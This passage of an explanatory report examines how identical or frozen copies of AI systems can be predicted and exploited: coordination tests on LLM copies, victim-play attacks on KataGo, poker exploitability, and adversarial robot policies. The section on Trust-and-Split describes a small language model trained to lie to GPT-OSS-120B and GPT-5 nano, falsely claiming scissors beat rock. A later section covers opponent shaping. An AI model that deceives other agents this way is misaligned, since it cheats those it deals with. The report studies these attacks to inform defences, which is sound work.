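| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies were more than twice as good as people at finding the same answer, but when they were supposed to differ, they gave the same answer far more often than people did. When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 percent of the time and copies of GPT-4o 39 percent. Copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93 percent of the time, about as often as when they could answer freely.

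The models had plenty of answers to choose from. When the researchers asked them to list 100 valid answers, or as many as there were, and then pick one at random, copies clashed only 12 percent of the time. Fair draws would have clashed about 2 percent of the time, assuming 100 answers for every question except the two about months and letters, which have 12 and 26.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they did worse without that instruction because, when told to differ, they mostly looked for an obscure answer instead of choosing at random. Copies that reason alike will often settle on the same obscure answer. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average, but it helped models that don't reason at length before answering. Raising the temperature to the maximum lowered agreement slightly in all three conditions, but the change was small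 enough to be due to chance.

Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas with the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human subjects. This made the copies' answers more like people's, but the copies were still much worse than people at differing from one another. This also suggests that changing the instructions is a weak substitute for having different individuals. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better at both tasks.

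Whatever lets copies agree without talking also lets an opponent with a copy guess what they will agree on. When models were asked to choose the same positive number as their partner, 78.8 percent of all answers were 1. Two answers drawn at random from that pool would match between 62 and 67 percent of the time. An opponent who always guessed 1 would be right 78.8 percent of the time, and so would predict the models better than they predict one another.

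Suppose the 100 copies in the route problem had no shared secret and tried to agree on a route by working out which was the most natural choice. The opponent could give its own copy the same problem and block the route it chose. If the copies tried to avoid the obvious route, the opponent could use its copy to reproduce that reasoning too. A secret shared seed lets the copies agree on a route that can't be worked out by reasoning alone, so an opponent with an identical copy still has to guess.

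People have the same problem to a lesser degree. Anyone who knows which answers Americans find obvious could predict some of the matches in the experiment. But the human subjects managed to differ 96 percent of the time without a tool, seed or plan, because two people rarely think of the same city or flower.

### Accidental variation

Some variation between copies is unintended. In the Thinking Machines experiment, server load changed the order in which numbers were added, which changed a model's answers even at temperature zero. Order can affect a sum because computers round. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

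This variation gives only limited protection against rehearsal. An opponent with the weights can't know how busy the server will be, but may still be able to predict the part of an answer that matters. In the experiment, an opponent who tried to predict the full text of an answer could have been right at most 78 times in 1,000, but one who only needed to predict where the model would say Richard Feynman was born could have guessed "Queens, New York" and been right 992 times. Most of the variation came in later details. A choice between two routes is more like the birthplace than the full text, because small rounding differences change it only if the model rates the routes almost equally.

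Even then, the odds would depend on rounding and traffic rather than on what the game requires. A player who needs to go left half the time gets little from a process that sends it left 99.2 percent of the time. The opponent may also be able to influence the process by sending the server many requests. Thinking Machines note that a server given an identical set of requests will produce the same outputs, so whoever controls all the traffic can in principle reproduce those outputs.

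A program could turn this accidental variation into more uniform randomness with a calculation like the one Valizadeh and Gohari use. The long answers in the experiment varied enough to produce a nearly fair coin toss this way. But a hardware random number generator would do the same job with less effort, and its output doesn't depend on how the operator runs the model.

Operators also have good reasons to remove the variation, since it makes errors harder to reproduce and interferes with training. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that hardware, software and numerical precision also affect the output, and describes a system that reduces the differences by calculating with more digits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a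 widely used program for running language models, built on Thinking Machines' method to offer consistent output. A group of copies that relied on accidental variation could therefore become fully predictable at temperature zero if the server's settings changed, even if the copies' weights and instructions stayed the same.

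## Exploits against frozen copies of superhuman Go programs

A secret seed can hide which of two good options a copy will choose, but it can't protect a copy that misjudges the situation. Go is a good game for studying such misjudgments because nothing on the board is hidden. From 2022 to 2024, researchers trained opponents against frozen copies of KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. The best of these opponents beat KataGo in almost every game, even though they play worse than most amateurs and KataGo plays far better than any human.

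### How KataGo learns and plays

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass one after the other.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search procedure, as its creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Given a position, the network estimates how plausible each next move is and how likely each side is to win. The search procedure tries the promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and continues from there. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

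KataGo learns by self-play, playing both sides of millions of games. Its network plays better with search than alone, so training the network to predict the moves that the search chose makes it stronger. The stronger network then improves the search, and the cycle repeats. By 2022, this had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of work by one Nvidia V100, a data-center chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search played about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with a search of 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best human.

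### Training an opponent by victim-play

In a method they call victim-play, Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves, but the adversary learned only from its own, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

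The adversary also searched before each move. When an ordinary Go program looks ahead, it picks the opponent's moves as it would pick its own. When the adversary's search reached the turn of its victim, KataGo, it instead ran KataGo's network and drew a move from the resulting probabilities.

The attack requires only grey-box access, which Wang and colleagues say exists "whenever the attacker can run a copy of the victim agent". During a game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

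A network with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong player, so at first it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore started training the adversary against early versions of KataGo, whose developers publish checkpoints (saved versions) from its entire training history. Once the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later checkpoint, and then let the victim search more.

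The adversary's simulation of the victim wasn't exact, because it drew moves from the victim's network and ignored the search that the victim does before it plays. The researchers also built a version that ran the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation for each simulated reply by the victim's number of visits, so a victim with 4,096 visits would require 4,096 times as much.

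### The passing trick and the captured ring

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them. The computer rules KataGo played under count every stone still on the board. The adversary secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, far ahead under human scoring, passed. The adversary passed too, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for the territory where those stones remained.

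This adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13 percent of what KataGo's training took. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15 percent of games if it approximated KataGo's replies and 88 percent if it simulated them exactly. KataGo won all 1,000 games against it when a simple rule stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change.

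The researchers then repeated the attack against KataGo with that rule in place, and the new adversary found a deeper flaw. The adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. For most of such a game, KataGo's network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

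The rule against early passing wasn't responsible for the flaw. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games at each of the two highest levels, the difference between 82 and 72 percent could be chance, but the drop from 97.3 percent could not. Search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

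Rehearsing the victim's replies exactly did not improve this attack in tests with up to 128 victim visits, though Wang and colleagues saw signs that it would help against victims that search more. The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and searching further did not help. KataGo made the mistake so dependably that the adversary could bring it about with only a rough guess at KataGo's replies.

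Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of what KataGo's training took. The adversary could beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, even though KataGo could beat any amateur, so it didn't win by being a better player. General strength at Go is therefore a poor guide to exploitability, since a best-responding opponent needs only the skills that work against one player.

### Other versions, other programs and human players

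An exploit found on one version of KataGo didn't always work on another. The researchers tested the adversary throughout its training against three versions: an early checkpoint, one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the latest. The exploits it learned while training against the early version worked poorly against the two later ones. By the end of its training, the adversary beat the latest version and did well against the middle one, but not against the early one.

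Wang and colleagues take this to mean that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses. This is probably because each checkpoint has different weights and therefore a different policy. Building and capturing a ring requires the victim to give suitable replies for a hundred moves or more, so a version that replies differently at some stage may never reach the losing position.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are superhuman programs that other groups trained separately. Without further practice, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Its search still simulated KataGo's replies, so it kept predicting the wrong moves. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs, as the adversary does, would normally win no games against such programs. The rates could also be high enough for an attacker who needs only one win. If the games are independent,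 a 6.1 percent win rate gives about a 72 percent chance of at least one win in 20 games.

People were better at using the adversary's strategy against other systems. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

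Other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Tencent's FineArt is closed-source, so outsiders couldn't download it to practice against. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers of other AI systems could likewise learn an exploit on an open system and use it on a closed one.

### Where the blind spot comes from

A surrounded group of stones can survive permanently if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Some apparent eyes are false, since the opponent can break the group apart around them. According to Wu, a useful rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for most groups but can fail for one that forms a ring. In his account, the network relies on patterns that fit ordinary groups and applies them wrongly to rings,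 which are very rare in its training games. People may make the same mistake at first but usually understand once somebody explains it.

This rarity may result from self-play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. If neither side recognizes that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, so their games will seldom contain examples that would correct the error. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research by the non-profit FAR.AI, says self-play might also reinforce predictable patterns that adversaries exploit.

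Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside KataGo's network on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. Later training on rings changed the same parts. This suggests roughly where the misjudgment arises, but not how to remove it in every position.

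### Attempts at a defense

Wu responded quickly, and from December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games began from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the patched networks, the adversary still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

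Tseng and colleagues tested this defense, which they call positional adversarial training, on later versions of the program that had received more than twice as much of this training. Fine-tuning the old adversary raised its win rate from 0 back to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much compute as the defense.

Another attack did not involve rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones in a position where it appeared able to capture one in return. But the recapture would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo gave the stones away even though its network receives an input that marks such illegal moves.

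The researchers told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added examples of them to the training games. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built larger rings and beat the new version too.

The second defense alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary against it for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new adversary beat the earlier KataGos. With enough search, each new KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, so the defender could also benefit from studying a frozen copy of its opponent.

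The researchers then trained a separate adversary against only the final version, starting from a checkpoint that had not yet learned to use rings. The adversary discovered its own ring attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the defended program.

The third defense changed the type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Vision transformer*, a companion page to the study, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A fine-tuned adversary beat it in 78 percent of games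 at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

The next table brings together results from the study and from another of its companion pages, *Positional adversarial training*.

| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
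| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

None of the defenses made the program safe at commonly used levels of search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits, so the nine-round version was superhuman at 512 visits, yet it lost four games in five to an opponent that relied on one strategy.

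Still, the defenses made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the undefended program lost 97.3 percent of its games to the first ring adversary, while the nine-round version lost only 4 percent to the separately trained adversary. The adversary that did better against the nine-round version was trained through all nine rounds, using 26 percent as much compute as the victim's training.

Humans also found it harder to copy the attacks. Pelrine reproduced the gift of two stones only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He needed more than 20 tries to make the fine-tuned ring attack work at 512 visits. After two failures with the larger ring, he used it to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, although the adversary had developed this attack against the May 2024 version.

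Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to withstand them, but finding a new flaw still took only a small fraction of the compute used to build the program. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They propose more efficient ways of generating attacks, as well as training methods other than self-play.

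### KataGo since the attacks

These results describe programs from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed since. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still calls it an unsolved research problem. Rings can differ in size, the eyes they enclose and the number of empty points around each group, and several groups may be fighting at once. Added examples can't cover every combination, so he expects the network to still misjudge some of them.

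Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They tested both on 24 recorded games by the original ring adversary. Their measure of the probability that the attack succeeds was 70.44 percent for the convolutional network and 23.91 percent for the mixed one. But the earlier defenses showed that a network that does better against an old adversary can still lose to one trained against it.

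KataGo's first official release with transformer support came out on July 29, 2026, according to its update log, *KataGo Distributed Training*, and a transformer now has the highest reliable rating on the project's list. The log describes gains in strength and efficiency but reports no test against a newly trained adversary. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and two networks with the same blind spot may never expose it, so the ratings can't show whether transformers resist such an adversary. The 2024 vision transformer was a much smaller effort, and Tseng and colleagues left open whether a deeper one would fix the vulnerability.

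### What the attackers gained from copies

The attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days of computation, which only had to be done once. If a thousand people were running the attacked version, that was about 2.2 GPU-days for each bot the attacker could beat.

Defenders can also patch a network once, and everyone who downloads it benefits. But every copy has to run any extra search itself on every move. Going from 512 to 4,096 visits takes roughly eight times as much computation each time, while the attacker only has to train once.

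A new version can reach many users quickly. AI Sensei, a company that analyzes Go games online, reported in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that its servers were using KataGo's strongest transformer a week after the release. The change would have blocked any exploit that worked on an older version but not on the new network, and it would have exposed all of the servers at once to any flaw in the new network.

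Randomizing the moves would probably not have helped. In a sample of nine wins by the gift attack, the games lasted from 289 to 415 moves, so the adversary could lead many different games to the same mistake rather than just replay one memorized game.

Different weights reduced the trained adversary's win rate from nearly 100 percent to 6.1 or 3.5 percent, but gave much less protection against a person who understood the exploit. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all learned by similar methods, which may be why they shared the flaw. Replacing identical copies with separately trained programs of the same kind could therefore still leave all of them open to one exploit.

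A frozen copy keeps making the same mistake, unlike a professional who has lost a game to the ring trick. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The attacker's private copy would then go out of date, and if the owner pooled the games from all the copies, a loss by one could help protect the rest.

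## Exploitable and unexploitable programs beyond Go

KataGo lost to trained adversaries because it kept making the same mistakes. If a frozen program made no serious mistakes, an opponent could gain little by studying a copy of it. Nobody knows how to compute such a program for Go, but researchers have come very close in one popular form of poker.

### A poker strategy that anyone can read

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. The rules fix the size of each bet and limit the number of raises. A player who bets only with good cards reveals that their cards are good, so a good strategy sometimes bets with bad ones, at random.

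*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports an essentially complete solution to heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker. The program, Cepheus, follows a fixed set of probabilities for every decision a player could face, about 320 trillion in all, or 14 trillion after removing equivalent ones.

The researchers computed the probabilities by having the software play against itself. For each decision, the software kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current mix of actions, and gave more probability to actions with higher totals. The calculation took 68.5 days on 200 computers.

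In a longer version of the paper, published under the same title, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) give Cepheus's exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. If it is $10, an opponent who plays the best response to Cepheus earns slightly less than one cent per hand.

A gain that small would take decades of play to distinguish from luck. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With a perfect counter-strategy, they could expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but chance would typically shift the result by about 39,000. They would still have about a 6 percent chance of finishing behind.

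The researchers also set up a website where visitors could play Cepheus and inspect its strategy. Over two years, visitors played more than 3.5 million hands and lost an average of 0.17 big blinds per hand. Most left before finishing a 100-hand match, so the average is weak evidence about how strong players would do. Among those who had played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 0.087 big blinds per hand, more than the 0.05 that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker player.

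Anyone can study Cepheus's fixed policy, but doing so gives an opponent almost no advantage, because no strategy does much better against it than any other good strategy. Its cards and random draws still have to stay hidden.

### Close matches can hide large weaknesses

Earlier limit poker programs also looked strong when they played one another. The table gives their losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

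| Program | Loss to a best-responding opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 did about as well against Cepheus as Polaris did, but was almost twice as exploitable. Cepheus plays defensively and does not adapt to an opponent's habits, so it wins only a small part of what a weak program could lose. To win the rest, an opponent would have to have studied Hyperborean 2009 specifically.

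In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, which raises the number of decisions to more than 10¹⁶⁰. That is too many to solve the game directly, so for years the best programs solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they rounded the real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how much poker programs can lose to an opponent who knows their strategies. Their method requires access to the probability that the program will take each action with each hand it might hold. At the start, all its possible hands are equally likely. Suppose the program always raises with a certain pair of aces, but raises only 20 percent of the time with a certain seven and two. After a raise, the aces are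 five times as likely as the seven and two. The method updates the probability of every possible hand in this way, then makes the bet that would earn the most if neither side bet again.

All four competition poker programs tested, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016, lost more than 3 big blinds per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose only 0.75. In the 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three. The programs' true exploitability could be higher, because the method used to measure it looks only one action ahead.

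Most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only two bet sizes. Their method lost to this program when it used only those two sizes, but won 2.4 big blinds per hand when it could also bet other amounts.

This attack depends on knowing what the program would have done with cards it doesn't hold. Someone with a copy of the program can look that up, but a human at the table without one would find the attack hard to carry out.

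### Repairing a program overnight

In January 2017, a no-limit poker program called Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days. It won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, according to its creators, Brown and Sandholm (2017). The result would be very unlikely by luck, and Libratus beat each of the four individually.

Libratus began with a detailed plan for the early betting rounds. From the third round on, it computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards. If the opponent bet an amount that wasn't in its plan, it computed a response to that exact amount. In smaller test games, responding to the exact amount made the program less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet did.

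Computing a strategy during play can also make a program more exploitable. Some earlier programs assumed the opponent would keep following the original plan, so an opponent could exploit them by doing something else. In one of Brown and Sandholm's test games, this approach made a program several times as exploitable as it would have been without any new calculation. Libratus mostly used a method that limits how much an opponent can gain by changing strategy.

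In the first two rounds, Libratus still usually rounded unplanned bets, but the professionals' bets helped identify possible weaknesses. Each night, its software checked which first-round bet sizes they had used most and how far these were from the planned ones. It then computed responses to some of them and added those that were ready by morning.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, game programs often learn to exploit an opponent's mistakes, but this leaves them open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy. Libratus therefore concentrated on its own flaws. Most of its repairs avoided this risk because they were designed to work against any opponent.

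When Libratus first computed a new strategy in a hand, it also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8 percent, so the professionals kept facing unfamiliar bets. Brown and Sandholm had found that removing rarely used actions seemed to help against an older program that didn't adapt. But removing them also made Libratus more predictable and therefore more exploitable, so they kept those actions in the later betting rounds.

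The match is good evidence that a program can withstand weeks of study by experts. It is weaker evidence for the value of the nightly repairs, because Libratus never played the professionals without them. The professionals also had no copy to practice against. Brown and Sandholm calculated exact exploitability only for the smaller games.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

An attacker can sometimes train against a copy while seeing only its actions. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play. Their approach was similar to the later victim-play attack on KataGo. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the number its victims had needed.

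In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker stopped the runner 47 percent of the time, while the adversary stopped it 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. The adversary fell into a contorted position, and seeing this made the runner move badly.

To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the runner's input so that the blocker always appeared to be in a typical starting position.

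| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner can't see the blocker | 78% | about 1% |

Seeing its opponent helped the runner against an ordinary blocker, but the adversarial blocker won only because the runner could see it. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of games.

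In a sumo game where falling over meant losing, the adversary knelt in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attack succeeded only 62 and 45 percent of the time against two others. The three victims had trained in the same way from different random starting points, so separate training gave them somewhat different weaknesses.

Training the victim further against an adversary protected it from that adversary. When the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that won by physically getting in the victim's way. They think many rounds of attack and retraining might protect against a wider range of attacks, but the later Go experiments show how much computation that can take.

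### Looking for weaknesses before release

Developers can also build this kind of attack into training. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of programs. Some of these, called exploiters, searched for flaws in the main programs so that the main programs could learn to correct them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* explains that a program that trains only against its latest version can learn to beat recent versions but remain weak against older ones.

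Attackers and developers can search for situations that a program handles badly, as well as for opponents that beat it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a search of a simulated football match for positions in which TiZero, a leading football program, did much worse than another program would have done in its place. Some of the failures involved the offside rule. This kind of search requires the searcher to be able to restart the same program from any position.

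In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, for a few days. The program won more than 99 percent of over 7,000 games, and only a small number of teams beat it. The players had little time and no copy to train against, so the result is better evidence of how strong the program was than of how exploitable it was. KataGo would also have won nearly all its games against the public before anyone discovered the ring attack.

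### Learning to cheat a language model

Language models have faced trained opponents too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies*, researchers had models play Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game in which two players divide some coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send each other a message, then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, each gets a share in proportion to their request. They earn the most together if they reveal their hands honestly and the player who values the coins more takes them all.

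The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 17 times as many parameters. After around 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. In some games it held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock, and told GPT-OSS-120B to ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B agreed, and in one published example it reasoned about how to split the coins without questioning the claim.

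The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model that the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's paid interface. The learner started winning after about 150 steps. Training took about 56 hours on a single data-center chip, and GPT-5 nano's answers cost around $300 in fees. An ordinary customer could therefore afford to train against a model this way, at least in a game this simple.

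The experiments show that a much weaker model can find a weakness in a stronger one if the stronger one stays the same while the weaker one practices. They don't show how easily a similar learner could exploit a current flagship, because the victims are small or mid-sized models from 2025. Both victims also ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have been enough to catch a false claim about rock-paper-scissors. The researchers ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once.

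### A predictable policy that rewards honesty

The researchers also trained models to cooperate with players who cooperate and retaliate against those who don't. A new learner that trained against a frozen copy of one of these models ended up cooperating.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. In the study's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table compares two frozen opponents that a learner could play for ten rounds. One always cooperates. The other plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

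| Learner's plan | Learner's points against constant cooperation | Learner's points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 |
| Defect only in the last round | 32 | 32 |

Tit-for-tat is completely predictable, but the learner gains little from knowing its strategy. The best the learner can do is cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. Tit-for-tat loses only 3 points this way. Being easy to study even helps it, since a learner that practices against a copy will discover that defecting earlier lowers its own score.

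The reciprocating models still did slightly worse than greedy opponents in Trust-and-Split, averaging 26.2 points per round against the opponents' 30. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy models instead of reciprocating ones, and the method failed in all three runs with a different model family. Just instructing a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliably in the bargaining games. The paper doesn't claim that its models would withstand every possible opponent.

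Reciprocity also needs a repeated game in which both sides can gain, so it would be no use in matching pennies.

### When an opponent can steer the updates

Libratus benefited from changing during the match, but learning from opponents can also make a program vulnerable in a different way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small language model play repeated games. The ordinary learner updated its weights after each 20-round episode to earn more against the behavior it had just seen. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its own moves affected the other copy's training.

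The shaper led the ordinary learner into exploitable play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. When two ordinary learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point per round. In games where the players' interests were closer, the shaper could use the same influence to encourage cooperation.

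The models had only 2 billion parameters and chose between two actions, so this is an early result. But it suggests that if the owner of many copies retrains them all on their recent experience, an opponent who knows the training method could rehearse how they will change as well as how they behave now. Libratus was less exposed to this because, although the professionals influenced which bets it studied, it computed most of its responses to work against any opponent.

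Frequent updates also make testing harder, because a company that updates its model every night would have less time to check each version. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, because retraining could introduce new problems.

### What makes a program hard to exploit

The size of the game explains much of the difference between Cepheus and the no-limit programs. For limit poker, researchers could compute a nearly safe strategy and check how much the best possible opponent would win against it. In larger games, they can usually find only a lower bound on that amount, by training or programming an opponent and seeing how much it wins. If that opponent fails, a better one might still succeed. A conversation between language models has far too many possible messages for anyone to check them all.

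Hidden information makes a game harder to solve, but it doesn't make exploitation inevitable. Cepheus is nearly safe in a game with hidden cards, while KataGo had a serious flaw in a game where both players see everything. When information is hidden, an opponent with a copy can also work out what the other copies are likely to know from what they do. For example, a negotiator with a copy of an AI buyer could estimate the highest price the buyer had instructions to accept, even if the buyer never revealed it.

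Computing moves during play helps if the program's estimates are accurate. Brown and Sandholm prove that if Libratus's estimates of what the opponent could earn are off by at most some amount, one version of its method adds no more than twice that amount to the lowest exploitability it could have achieved, so the guarantee is useless when the errors are large. The theorem doesn't cover KataGo's search, but KataGo had a similar problem, since searching further didn't reliably correct its network's misjudgment of rings.

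## Shared software and the evasion of widely deployed detectors

A flaw in an operating system or a mail filter can expose millions of computers because they all run the same code, while a flaw in a Go program makes its users lose some games. Security specialists debated this danger about twenty years before companies began running large numbers of copies of one AI.

### The argument over Windows

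Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was a security risk. Mandl (2003), in *CyberINsecurity*, circulated the report's introduction, which warned that nearly all users' computers relied on one operating system with the same vulnerabilities worldwide. Anyone who found a way into one of these computers could use it to get into most of the others.

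The report compared this to farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. According to the digital rights group EDRi, it called for government intervention. *The Cost of Principle* (2003), a blog post from the same week, quotes its central demand: "The goal must be to break the monoculture." Daniel Geer lost his job at the security company @stake, which said he had published without its approval. Geer later wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably been the first to use the word, in 1997.

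The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, had shown the danger earlier in 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. All its victims had the same flaw in a Microsoft database product, and each infected machine attacked others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes these two mechanisms, as common-mode failure and propagation through dependencies, and points out that systems can fail together without one causing another to fail. Copies of an AI share their flaws from the start, and whether a failure also spreads among them depends on whether they exchange messages or share tools.

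Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual view of monoculture was too simple. They sorted attacks by what the attacker exploits. A monoculture helps against attacks on badly configured systems, such as ones with a default password, because experts can work out one safe configuration and install it everywhere. A monoculture hurts when attackers exploit a programming error. Mixing operating systems does little to stop attacks that exploit trust, such as getting an employee to open an attachment that seems to come from a colleague. They recommended keeping the monoculture and adding automatic differences between copies.

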